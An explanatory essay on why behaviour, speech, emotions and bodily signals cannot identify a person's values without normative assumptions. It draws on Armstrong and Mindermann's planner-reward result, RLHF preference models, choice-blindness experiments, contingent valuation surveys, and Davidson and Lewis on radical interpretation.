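# Stated preferences, emotions and bodily signals as evidence about human values

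## Why behaviour alone does not separate wants from errors

Preference inference means working out what a person values from evidence about them. Economists use it to predict how car buyers would respond to a new tax. Machine-learning researchers use it to give robots and other AI systems goals that nobody can write down by hand. Researchers usually observe what people choose to do and assume that they do it because it serves them.

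People make mistakes, so their behaviour does not always show what they want. A woman who wants to stop smoking might light a cigarette after dinner. Perhaps she wanted the cigarette more than she wanted to stop. Or perhaps she wanted to stop more, but craving or habit kept her from acting on what she valued. Her behaviour looks the same either way, but anyone who wanted to help her would need to know which explanation was right, because they should help her smoke in the first case and help her stop in the second.

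### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this ambiguity. The reward, R, is a function that represents what a person values by assigning a score R(s, a), here between −1 and 1, to each action a in each situation s. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. The planner, p, is the rule, including all its errors and biases, that turns the person's reward into a policy, so p(R) = π.

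A planner may be perfectly rational, or it may have flaws such as forgetfulness, discounting the future too steeply or giving in to cravings. A planner and a reward form a compatible pair if together they produce exactly the observed policy. Both explanations of the smoker's behaviour are compatible pairs. One combines a reward that favours cigarettes with a planner that gets her what she values, and the other combines a reward that favours stopping with a planner that gives in to cravings.

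A record of someone's behaviour, however long, cannot by itself rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Everything a smoker will ever do is therefore compatible with a desire to smoke, with a desire to stop, and even with an overriding desire to collect stamps.

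To say that a planner which ignores its input is not a planner at all is to make a judgement about what planning ought to look like. That judgement may be right, but no record of behaviour contains it.

Anyone who has to act on a reward without knowing it risks doing badly. To show how badly, Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied machines that receive corrupted reward signals. Regret here is a technical term for the gap between the best achievable total reward and the total that a course of action delivers. Whatever a helper decides to do, there is some reward under which the helper's regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Because behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, it cannot rule out that reward.

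### Three degenerate pairs and a sign flip

The planner in the proof is strange, but it and several others are very easy to build. Suppose a man can have tea or coffee and takes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that reproduce this choice.

- **The indifferent planner with an empty reward, (p_π, 0).** Tea and coffee both score 0, as does everything else in the man's life. The planner returns "tea" regardless.
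- **The greedy planner with a reward read off from his behaviour, (p_g, R_π).** The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. R_π gives 1 to whatever he in fact does and 0 to everything else, so tea scores 1, coffee scores 0, and he takes tea.
- **The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward, (−p_g, −R_π).** Now tea scores −1 and coffee 0, and the planner picks the lowest score available. He detests tea and unfailingly orders it.

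Applied to a whole life, the greedy pair implies that a person wanted every mistake he made, including missing the train and dropping the cup. This problem is easy to miss in the breakfast example. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices, an approach called revealed preference, come close to the same conclusion when they take the method too far. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean that one wanted to fail.

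The last of the three pairs is an example of a general trick, the sign flip. Any planner p has a counterpart −p, which reverses the reward it receives and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). If −p is given the opposite reward, −R, the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Flipping the signs also works on sensible explanations. Say the man scores tea at 0.6 and coffee at 0.2, and his planner picks the better drink except on hurried mornings, when he grabs whichever cup is nearer. The flipped pair scores tea at −0.6 and coffee at −0.2, and its planner picks the worse drink, with the same exception for hurried mornings. Both pairs predict the same choices, but they differ on whether a hurried coffee left him slightly worse or better off than tea would have, and on which drink a considerate host should pour him.

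### Why more observation does not help

Researchers have long known that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, but the ambiguity they were used to was much milder. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes demonstrations, such as drivers' routes, and searches for a reward that would make them good choices. Economists separately developed nearly the same mathematics, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and traces them to a shared assumption that people act to maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and that whatever looks random comes from things the observer cannot see or from noise in the choice. This assumption can be good enough to be useful. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted route preferences with 360 million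 parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Even with the planner assumed, the reward is not unique. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling them all, changes nothing that anyone cares about. The reward can also vary in a less obvious way, called shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem for a planner that chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. If the environment and the rate β at which the person discounts the future are held fixed, the policy determines the reward only up to a term Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)], where Φ is any function of the situation s and s′ is the situation that comes next. This term adds a bonus for the current situation and subtracts the expected, discounted bonus for the next one. Over a lifetime, everything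 cancels except the bonus for the starting point, which no choice can affect.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an example closely related to R_π. The logarithm of the policy, log π(a | s), is itself a reward that reproduces the behaviour exactly.

This older ambiguity is limited, though, because all the rewards in such a family rank the available actions in the same order once the actions' consequences are counted. The rewards can also lead to different behaviour when the environment changes, so watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can distinguish them. Economists can also resolve the ambiguity by assuming a value for one payoff, such as zero for a reader who gives up on a serial.

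Neither remedy works when the planner is unknown. Compatible pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy, even in environments that nobody has tried yet. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start, so watching the person would add no information.

In an informal version of the result, Armstrong describes an agent in a world with three buttons. Its whole program is to press the first button until somebody presses the third, then press the second until somebody presses the third again, and then switch back. The agent could want the first button pressed, with the third acting as a kind of coercion. It could want the second pressed, so that the third sets it free. Or it might always be rational, with a preference that changes whenever somebody presses the third button. All three interpretations fit, even though the observer has the agent's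 source code.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies agents that are still learning to choose well, shows how much an observer's conclusions depend on the assumed planner. If the observer assumes only that the agent is a "no-regret" learner (roughly, that its average regret shrinks towards zero with practice), the observer can infer from behaviour the agent's favourite action in each situation but, in general, not how it ranks the rest. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational (the exponential rule above), there are guarantees on how far the inferred reward can be from the true one.

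The Boltzmann rule describes people poorly because it assumes that they estimate values perfectly and err only at random. A smoker who gives in at nine every evening errs systematically, so an algorithm that allows only for random errors will infer that she wants the cigarette.

### Why simplicity does not help either

Theories with identical predictions are common and usually harmless. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around just as general relativity prescribes. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but that hardly matters, because an engineer would get the same answers from both. The choice between theories of a person's preferences matters even when they predict the same behaviour, because somebody may act on them. A reader's comment under the essay gives two examples.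 A machine might decide that a man's coffee habit is a mistake and help him drink less. By the same reasoning, it might decide that his never having tried heroin is a mistake, since after trying it he would behave like someone who wants it.

The standard way to choose between explanations that fit the same evidence is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns the simplest compatible pair into the policy π. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs ("always return π", or "score 1 for whatever π does"), so each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The sign flip adds even less, only two minus signs. The flipped pair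 is therefore about as simple as the original, and a preference for short explanations gives almost no basis for deciding whether a person wants something or its exact opposite.

Three of these results are proved outright: every reward is compatible with every policy, the three degenerate pairs are compatible, and the sign flip preserves behaviour. The simplicity results are proved only for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning those in which the steps above are short. The result fails in a language rigged to give the sensible pair the one-character code "0", and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's informal version in a series on value learning, finds the proof suggestive but says it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to every complexity penalty that machine-learning practitioners use.

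Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgement about what a person wants and where she goes wrong, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. This part is a conjecture, and they label it as one. Their arguments for it are qualitative:

- A sensible pair has to fix the size of every bias in every situation. It must settle, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
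- People disagree about what counts as rational, between cultures and within them, so any particular verdict carries extra information.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a recipe for a very long time without finding one.

I would not lean hard on these — no.

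## Why a new signal needs its own interpretation model

If behaviour cannot show whether the smoker wants her cigarette, an observer can ask her, watch her face as she lights up, or record her pulse with a wrist sensor. A signal here means any evidence about a person's values other than the choice itself.

Suppose she says that she wants to stop, and her pulse jumps as she reaches for the packet. Her words may be an honest report, or they may be what she tells anyone who looks disapproving. Her pulse may have jumped because she was eager, because she felt guilty, or because she had just climbed the stairs. To infer her reward from her words or pulse, the observer needs an interpretation model, q, which describes how a person's reward and circumstances produce the signal. Nobody observes q directly, just as nobody observes the planner, so the original ambiguity may return in the choice of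 q.

### The argument in steps

1. A signal is evidence about a person's reward only in combination with an interpretation model.
2. Observers can record what people do and which signals they give off. They cannot record the reward, the planner or the interpretation model.
3. For every reward, some planner and some interpretation model together reproduce the whole record.
4. The record therefore rules out no reward until the observer knows something about the planner or the interpretation model.
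5. Anything the observer brings in to learn about the interpretation model is either more of the record or somebody's judgement about what a signal means.
6. Such a judgement is one more signal, with an interpretation model of its own, unless the observer simply accepts it.

So the observer has to assume something that the record does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption "normative" if it favours one explanation over another that predicts the same observations. Therefore, no signal or collection of signals identifies a person's values without at least one normative assumption.

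### From a pair to a triple

The claim that every reward fits the whole record is a piece of mathematics, and its proof is short. A person is now a triple (p, q, R) instead of a pair. The planner works as before, so p(R) = π, the full policy. The interpretation model takes the reward and the context and returns a signal:

signal = q(R, context)

Context is everything else that affects the signal, such as the stairs, the disapproving doctor and the hours since the last cigarette. Let σ be the complete list of signals the person would give off across all contexts, and write q(R) = σ for short. A triple is compatible with the evidence if p(R) = π and q(R) = σ.

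The third step holds because any reward forms a compatible triple with the planner from the earlier proof, which always returns π, and an interpretation model that always returns σ. Although a planner that ignores what a person wants looks contrived, an interpretation model that ignores it can be sensible. For example, it is the right model for a pulse that changes only when the person climbs stairs.

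The sign flip also applies to the interpretation model. If we define −q(R) = q(−R), by analogy with −p, then −q(−R) = σ, just as −p(−R) = π. Flipping the signs of the planner, the interpretation model and the reward together therefore changes nothing anyone could observe.

However, all three have to be reversed together, so a signal does rule out some explanations. Suppose a man orders tea and smiles at it. His order alone could mean that he detests tea and always orders what he detests. If he smiles at things he likes and scowls at things he detests, the smile rules that explanation out. An observer who still believes he detests tea must also assume that he smiles at things he detests, which is a stranger explanation.

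### A toy count

An invented example shows how many hypotheses a signal rules out. A man prefers either tea or coffee. His planner is either straight, so he orders the drink he prefers, or inverted, so he orders the other. His smile is likewise either straight or inverted, which makes eight hypotheses in total.

| He prefers | Planner | Smile | He orders | He smiles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | straight | straight | tea | tea |
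| tea | straight | inverted | tea | coffee |
| tea | inverted | straight | coffee | tea |
| tea | inverted | inverted | coffee | coffee |
| coffee | straight | straight | coffee | coffee |
| coffee | straight | inverted | coffee | tea |
| coffee | inverted | straight | tea | coffee |
| coffee | inverted | inverted | tea | tea |

If he orders tea and smiles at it, only the top and bottom rows are consistent with this. Any other result would also have left two possible rows, and the two always differ on which drink he likes.

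Suppose the observer now has K signals, such as the man's smile, his words, his pulse and how fast he decides. There is one yes-or-no question about the reward, one about the planner and one about each signal, so there are 2^(K+2) hypotheses. The order and the K signals give the observer K + 1 bits of data. Each bit rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so two always remain. With ten signals, the observer starts with 4,096 hypotheses and eliminates 4,094. He then knows whether the smile points the same way as the order and whether the pulse points the same way as the smile, but not which way any of them points.

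Fixing the sign of one signal by assumption determines all the rest. If the observer assumes that the smile is straight, then the man likes tea, his planner is straight, and the direction of every other signal follows. Which sign the observer fixes doesn't affect the count, but it matters a great deal to whether the answer is right. Economists who assume that people choose what serves them have fixed the planner's sign.

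People's preferences and the meaning of their signals can also change with context. The man may smile sincerely at home but politely at his in-laws', and he may like tea only in the morning. If the reward and every sign can differ between contexts, two hypotheses survive in each context, so C contexts leave 2^C explanations. Thirty contexts leave more than a billion. The observer must either fix a sign in every context or assume that something, such as the meaning of the smile, stays the same across them.

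Deciding which contexts count as the same is itself a judgement. The essay *Normative assumptions* describes someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, which nobody finds irrational. People see a change in choice as irrational only when it happens for a reason they consider irrelevant, so a theory of rationality consists largely of claims about which reasons should be irrelevant.

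The toy case understates the observer's difficulty by leaving out many explanations that could fit a real smile, which may have nothing to do with the drink or may respond partly to the drink and partly to the company. But it also overstates the difficulty by treating an inverted smile as just as plausible as a straight one, which hardly any host would do.

### Speech is already part of the policy

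The signals in the toy case all have the same form, but in practice there are two kinds, and the argument applies to each in a different way.

Talking, keeping a diary, ticking a box on a survey and smiling for a photographer are all actions, so they are part of a person's policy. An observer who knows the smoker's full policy already knows everything the smoker will ever say. Armstrong and Mindermann's original theorem therefore covers speech and deliberate expression without q.

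Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that an observer could add psychology papers, Wikipedia and all human fiction to the record of a person, and one of the simplest explanations would still be that the person is always rational. On that explanation, all this writing consists of speech acts, meaning things people say for their effect, as a dishonest politician does. Adding the policies of every other human would not change this.

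In a poker game, Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. This gives her a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, so both players must show their cards. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose. As *Poker example* notes, her call narrows down the combination of what she believes and what she wants but neither of them separately, which matches the result of the toy count.

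*Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that watching Alice for longer cannot by itself show whether she wants money or Bob. She might respond to Bob's flirting, confess to her closest friends, or play differently after glimpsing his cards, and for a human Alice such evidence would normally be enough. But an agent could want Bob and still flirt, confess and play in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would. The essay grants that such an agent is not human by our usual models of what people are like, but the observer rules her out only by assuming those models.

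### Signals from inside the body

A heart rate is different, because nobody chooses it. The policy lists actions, and a pulse is not an action, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as stated does not apply to it. This is where the extended argument with q is needed. (An observer could instead count the pulse as one more output of the person. The planner and the interpretation model would then merge into a single function from the reward to everything observable, and the same one-line proof would apply to that function.)

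Evidence from inside the head looks more promising, since it might reveal the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the poker example with two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this situation, but anyone who reads the code would conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

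This gets round the theorem, which assumed that the observer sees only behaviour, but it works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. The quantity named "chance of winning", for example, has to be an estimate of the chance of winning. A programmer could have swapped the names, and the parts of a brain have no names. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans can help to some extent by showing how a brain handles particular concepts or images. Somebody still has to decide which brain activity counts as wanting.

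*Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes to look for the mental models in which people tag outcomes as better or worse, and to treat these tags as the raw material of preferences. In the comments, a critic calls this more specific than earlier proposals and the value-learning approach they are most optimistic about. But the critic also points out that a person thinking about a friend has a small model of the friend in mind, which includes the friend's own tags. An observer who finds a tag in the brain must therefore know whose it is. Someone must also decide whether a reflex expresses a value. The author reasonably answers that it does not, though a person's attitude to the reflex may. No scan could have supplied that answer, because it is a judgment about what counts as a value.

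### Where the labelled cases come from

Researchers usually learn an interpretation model by calibration, which means fitting q to cases where they regard people's rewards as already known. For example, a researcher might film people tasting drinks, note which drinks they liked, and train a program to link their facial expressions to those notes. But the notes are based either on what the tasters told her or on what she and her colleagues thought.

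*Normative assumptions* describes how the regress starts. People sometimes lie about their values, so one might train a machine to detect lies from a labelled database, but those labels are human statements too. The essay proposes first teaching a machine to recognise the main human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, and only then letting it interpret what people say. The essay concedes that the emotion labels are also human answers.

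The same essay shows by example what a label adds. In anchoring experiments, people offer less for a product after hearing an unrelated low number. In a hypothetical second version, the seller insults or compliments the buyer, and in a third, the organisers also broadcast the whole exchange to the world. The offers might move in the same way each time, but the author would classify the first shift as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. A machine trained on these labels would learn a real distinction, but that distinction would come from the author's view that public humiliation is relevant to what people value and random numbers are not.

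A reader of the essay goes further, suggesting that someone might simply enjoy anchoring on numbers and be willing to pay for the pleasure, as other people pay for chocolate. People usually dismiss this on the grounds that anchoring isn't the sort of thing people care about, but no record of behaviour contains that reason.

Engineers who build systems from human judgements already rely on such assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and an algorithm looks for a reward that would explain their comparisons. Suppose a woman watches two clips of a delivery robot and prefers the second. Her click would be the same whether she liked it because more parcels arrived or because the robot made better decisions from a worse starting point. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable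 if unlimited comparisons generated by that model would be enough to recover a reward equivalent to the true one for choosing actions. Because the definition concerns comparisons generated by the model, a model can be identifiable even if people don't make comparisons that way.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) also start from the problem that a model that describes people poorly may lead to a poor estimate of what they want. They tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in the way the model requires, rather than changing the model to suit the people. That would be a sensible way to make q more accurate, but the researchers would still need q, since they must assume that a person who follows the model's rule is applying it to her own reward.

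The choice of model matters for inferences from behaviour as well. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) observes that the ambiguity of the reward depends on the behavioural model. It also notes that most researchers assume exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the first days of delay reduce the value by a larger fraction than later days do, probably fits people better. It also allows the smoker to prefer stopping next month but smoking tonight.

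*Figuring out what Alice wants* recommends that a machine learn only the interpretation models that people use on one another, because it could then work out anybody's values. The critic in the comments replies that how people infer each other's preferences is just as impossible to identify from the record as the preferences themselves. The author agrees that it is no easier, but doesn't consider either task impossible. I think the critic is right about the logic, but the proposal may still save labour because one good interpretation model would work for many people.

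### How much the argument establishes

The regress ends when somebody accepts a judgement without requiring a further signal to support it, so it matters a lot how many such judgements an observer needs. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples ("this is a bias", "people are at least weakly rational") give a machine a rough model of what a preference is. It can then start to use psychology papers and novels as information about people instead of as more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled in the brain that the examples do not generalise. The machine makes errors as soon as it leaves the labelled cases, and making it more intelligent does not help.

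Armstrong illustrates the danger with a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is far worse than war and war is worse than peace. A sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how warfare has changed since. But to ask those questions, the reader must already know roughly what preferences and biases are. A machine without that knowledge could have all of human literature and still be unable to use it. Nobody has shown which of the two scenarios is true.

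A second signal can reduce the number of assumptions needed, but not to zero. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people often approve of more patience than they show. If the same preferences underlie both, the gap must come from bias, but it does not show whether the bias is in the actions or the approval. Martin supposes that approval is usually less biased, or at least differently biased, and accepts that the method would still need some labels.

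The argument does not show that signals are uninformative. Say a host has no idea whether his guest prefers tea or coffee, but is 80 per cent sure that the guest's smile is straight. When the guest smiles at the tea, the host should put the odds on tea at 4 to 1. Had he been only 50 per cent sure, the smile would have left the odds even. The signal is worth as much as the host's confidence in his interpretation model, and he cannot get all of that confidence from the guest's smiles and orders. (Several signals would raise the odds further only if they do not all mislead for the same reason.)

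Some assumptions are less doubtful than others. Armstrong complains that people misread the original result as either irrelevant or implying that nobody can know anything. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's wants and lapses all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone. *Figuring out what Alice wants* gives anger and drunkenness as examples: most people can tell when someone is angry, and most agree that drink impairs judgement.

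An assumption that people share gives an observer a reasonable place to start, though agreement does not prove it true. Shared assumptions let the observer reject the idea that a man who orders tea every day and beams at every cup detests it. They help much less with the smoker, because sensible people who know all the facts about her still disagree about what she wants.

### An objection from scientific instruments

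A critic can reply that the argument proves too much, because every scientific instrument needs an interpretation model. An astronomer who infers a star's speed from a shift in the colour of its light relies on a theory of light, and she tests that theory with other instruments that depend on theories of their own. Someone ingenious could invent a theory on which all these instruments mislead her in consistent ways, yet nobody concludes that astronomers cannot measure a star's speed. If the argument does not undermine that measurement, it should not undermine the use of smiles and heart rates as evidence about values either.

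The first reply is that it matters what people want the answer for. An engineer needs only predictions, so a rival theory that makes the same ones, such as the theory about invisible angels, does no harm. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this purpose with the one people have when they ascribe preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which one treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it better. But people who ask what somebody prefers usually hope to satisfy the preference, and correctly predicting his orders and smiles is not enough for that.

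## What people say they want

The most direct way to find out whether the smoker wants her cigarette is to ask her. Doctors, pollsters and economists often get useful answers by asking people what they want. A guest who asks for tea, for example, nearly always wants tea. But people also answer questions for reasons other than describing their values accurately.

### From a value to an answer

Suppose the smoker's doctor asks whether she wants to stop, and she replies, "I want to stop." Her reply depends on what she values, how well she knows what she values, how much of it she is willing to tell the doctor, how the doctor worded the question, and what her words mean. The interpretation model q is therefore a chain:

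reward → her belief about her reward → what she is willing to disclose → her reply to this question → what the listener takes the reply to mean

To infer the reward from the reply, the listener has to work back through every step between them, and any one of those steps can fail even if the others don't.

People may not have a reward to report. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than simply looking them up. If the smoker had no settled view before the doctor asked, her reply describes a preference she constructed on the spot and may no longer hold by the evening.

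A smoker who tells her doctor she wants to quit may have a settled preference for smoking. She may be unaware of it, having heard so often that smokers want to stop that she sincerely assumes she does too. Or she may know she would rather smoke and say otherwise to avoid a lecture.

The wording can mislead a listener even when the speaker is honest and knows what she wants. If the doctor had asked, "Would you like to be a non-smoker?", she could truthfully have said yes, although she would refuse to go through the miserable month it takes to become one. She may also use "stop" to mean that she will no longer smoke indoors, and "want" to mean that she thinks she ought to.

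A doctor hears much the same thing from a patient who is too embarrassed to admit a preference as from one who is sincerely wrong about what she wants. An anonymous questionnaire makes it easier for the first patient to admit the preference, but it doesn't help the second.

### Reasons people cannot report

Psychologists can test how well people know their own minds by setting up a choice whose cause only the psychologists know. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes how 52 shoppers judged four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

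Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own choices often don't look inward at all. They apply a theory that everybody shares about why people choose things, so outside observers who guess at the reasons tend to give the same ones. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, doubt that the stocking experiment shows this. The shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever they saw no difference. In that case, position would have affected only the order in which they looked, and they would have had no reason to mention it.

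Nisbett and Wilson's claim, even if it is right, is only about causes. They grant that a person knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. A smoker could be wrong about why she lights up after dinner and still be right that she wants to stop.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) came closer to testing preferences in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps, even counting those they claimed afterwards to have suspected. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, as when a man who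 had picked a woman without earrings explained his choice by saying that he liked earrings.

This failure to notice, which the researchers call choice blindness, also occurs with moral opinions, which people might be expected to hold firmly. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral views that secretly reversed two of the statements they had just rated. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked.

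These results could mean that the participants had real preferences and lost track of them, or that they hardly cared which face they got. The researchers could count an unnoticed swap as a mistake only if they assumed that the first choice was the true preference, and that assumption is normative.

In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had mistaken a face they rejected for the one they chose became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. Asking people what they prefer can therefore change their preferences. If a doctor mistakenly writes "patient wants to stop" and reads it back, the patient may come to want to stop.

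### Putting a price on birds

Governments sometimes have to value things that nobody sells, such as the wildlife killed by an oil spill. Economists therefore ask people how much they would pay to prevent the damage, a method called contingent valuation. Critics of these surveys have two main complaints.

People say they would pay more than they actually do, a gap called hypothetical bias. List and Gallet (2001) pooled 29 experiments and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. Murphy and colleagues (2005) looked at 28 studies that used the same method for real and hypothetical payments, and found a median ratio of only 1.35. A few very large ratios had pulled up the average, so the typical exaggeration may be fairly modest.

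Defenders of the surveys also object to judging them against actual donations. Someone who loves a nature reserve may give nothing because she hopes that other people will pay for it. Her donation then understates how much she values the reserve, and her hypothetical answer may be more accurate. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions*, argue that economists should expect honest answers only from respondents who believe that the survey will affect what the government does and that they may have to pay.

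The other complaint is that people's answers barely change with the size of the benefit. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation*, points out that the questionnaire also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Respondents who focused on the percentages saw three small and similar problems. Carson (1997) reviewed tests of this kind and found that in most of them people offered more money for larger quantities. This is good evidence against the claim that respondents ignore quantity altogether, but it doesn't establish that their offers rise by the right amount.

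Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) suggest that people who say in surveys how much they would pay for a public good are buying moral satisfaction. If so, their answers may accurately report that satisfaction, since giving $80 to save birds feels about equally good however many birds there are. An economist who multiplies those answers by the number of households to estimate what the birds are worth to people would then be mistaking the satisfaction of giving for the value people place on the birds.

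### When the meaning of the words is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the listener knows what the words mean. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could work that out from nothing. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter who knows neither a stranger's language nor his beliefs seems to face a circle. He needs to know what the stranger believes to find out what his sentences mean, and he needs to know what the sentences mean to find out what the stranger believes. Davidson proposed holding one of the two fixed while working out the other.

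In his later "unified theory", Davidson added desire as a further unknown. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, describes the procedure in two stages. First, the interpreter observes which of two sentences the stranger would rather have true. The pattern of choices is supposed to show which of the stranger's words works like "not both", and from that word the interpreter can define "and", "or" and the rest. The interpreter then uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to derive a degree of belief and a degree of desire for each sentence from the choices. The interpreter assigns meanings only in the second stage, following a principle of charity that most of the sentences the stranger holds true should come out true.

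Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a stranger called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what every particle in his brain is doing, has done, and would do in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes and wants, expressed in both Karl's language and the interpreter's, and what Karl's sentences mean. Lewis wanted to know what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, and was not proposing a practical method.

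No amount of physics supplies the answer without principles that connect it to beliefs and desires. Lewis lists six, all of which he takes from common sense. For values, two of them matter most:

- **Rationalisation.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his actions should be those with the highest expected value by his own lights.
- **Charity.** Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, after allowing for his different life.

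Lewis makes the second idea more exact. He says the interpreter and Karl must share a set of basic values, V, which yields roughly the interpreter's desires when combined with the interpreter's beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with Karl's beliefs. Suppose Karl drinks vinegar every morning. A charitable interpreter looks for a belief that would lead someone with ordinary values to drink it, perhaps that vinegar prevents colds, rather than concluding that Karl values sourness above everything. Lewis adds "roughly" because training can change basic values too, as when people learn to like raw eel.

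These principles rule out the sign flip. A Karl who always orders what he detests shares no basic values with anybody, and his desires give him no reason to act as he does. But charity can rule him out only because it is a normative assumption. Lewis anticipates the complaint that the interpreter is merely going by his own opinion of what Karl ought to want, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

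That reply works well for the vinegar example but badly for the smoker. An interpreter who hates smoking will think it charitable to suppose that she wants to stop, and one who enjoys smoking will think the opposite. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue more generally that interpreters with different values would read the same person differently.

Lewis's treatment of speech is also of limited help to pollsters. One of his principles is that people's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. To know whether Karl has such a reason, the interpreter must already know something about his desires. Lewis suspects that there should be a companion principle for desires, but admits that he cannot quite state it. In his preferred method, the interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as one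 more kind of behaviour, and then works out what his sentences mean.

Lewis thought that two different interpretations could not both satisfy all the principles perfectly, and said that a proof that they could would convince him only that he had missed a principle. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Jeffrey's theory, on which both philosophers relied, does allow several interpretations, because in general it determines only the product of how likely Karl thinks a sentence is to be true and how much he would like it to be true.

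To see the problem, take a sentence s and its opposite, with scores invented for the purpose:

| | Reading 1: belief × desire | Reading 2: belief × desire |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| not s | 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24 | 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 |

Both readings fit the same choices. If Karl holds a sentence true whenever he thinks it more likely than not, he holds s true on the first reading and the opposite of s true on the second. On a wet morning, a charitable interpreter would then translate s as "it is raining" on the first reading and as "it is not raining" on the second.

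One can repair the theory by assuming that for everything Karl considers, there is something he would like even more, but real people probably don't have such unlimited desires. Other repairs require the interpreter to know facts about Karl's mind that cannot be learned from physics. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim only that every existing decision theory has one of these problems, and they assume that there is a fact about what Karl believes.

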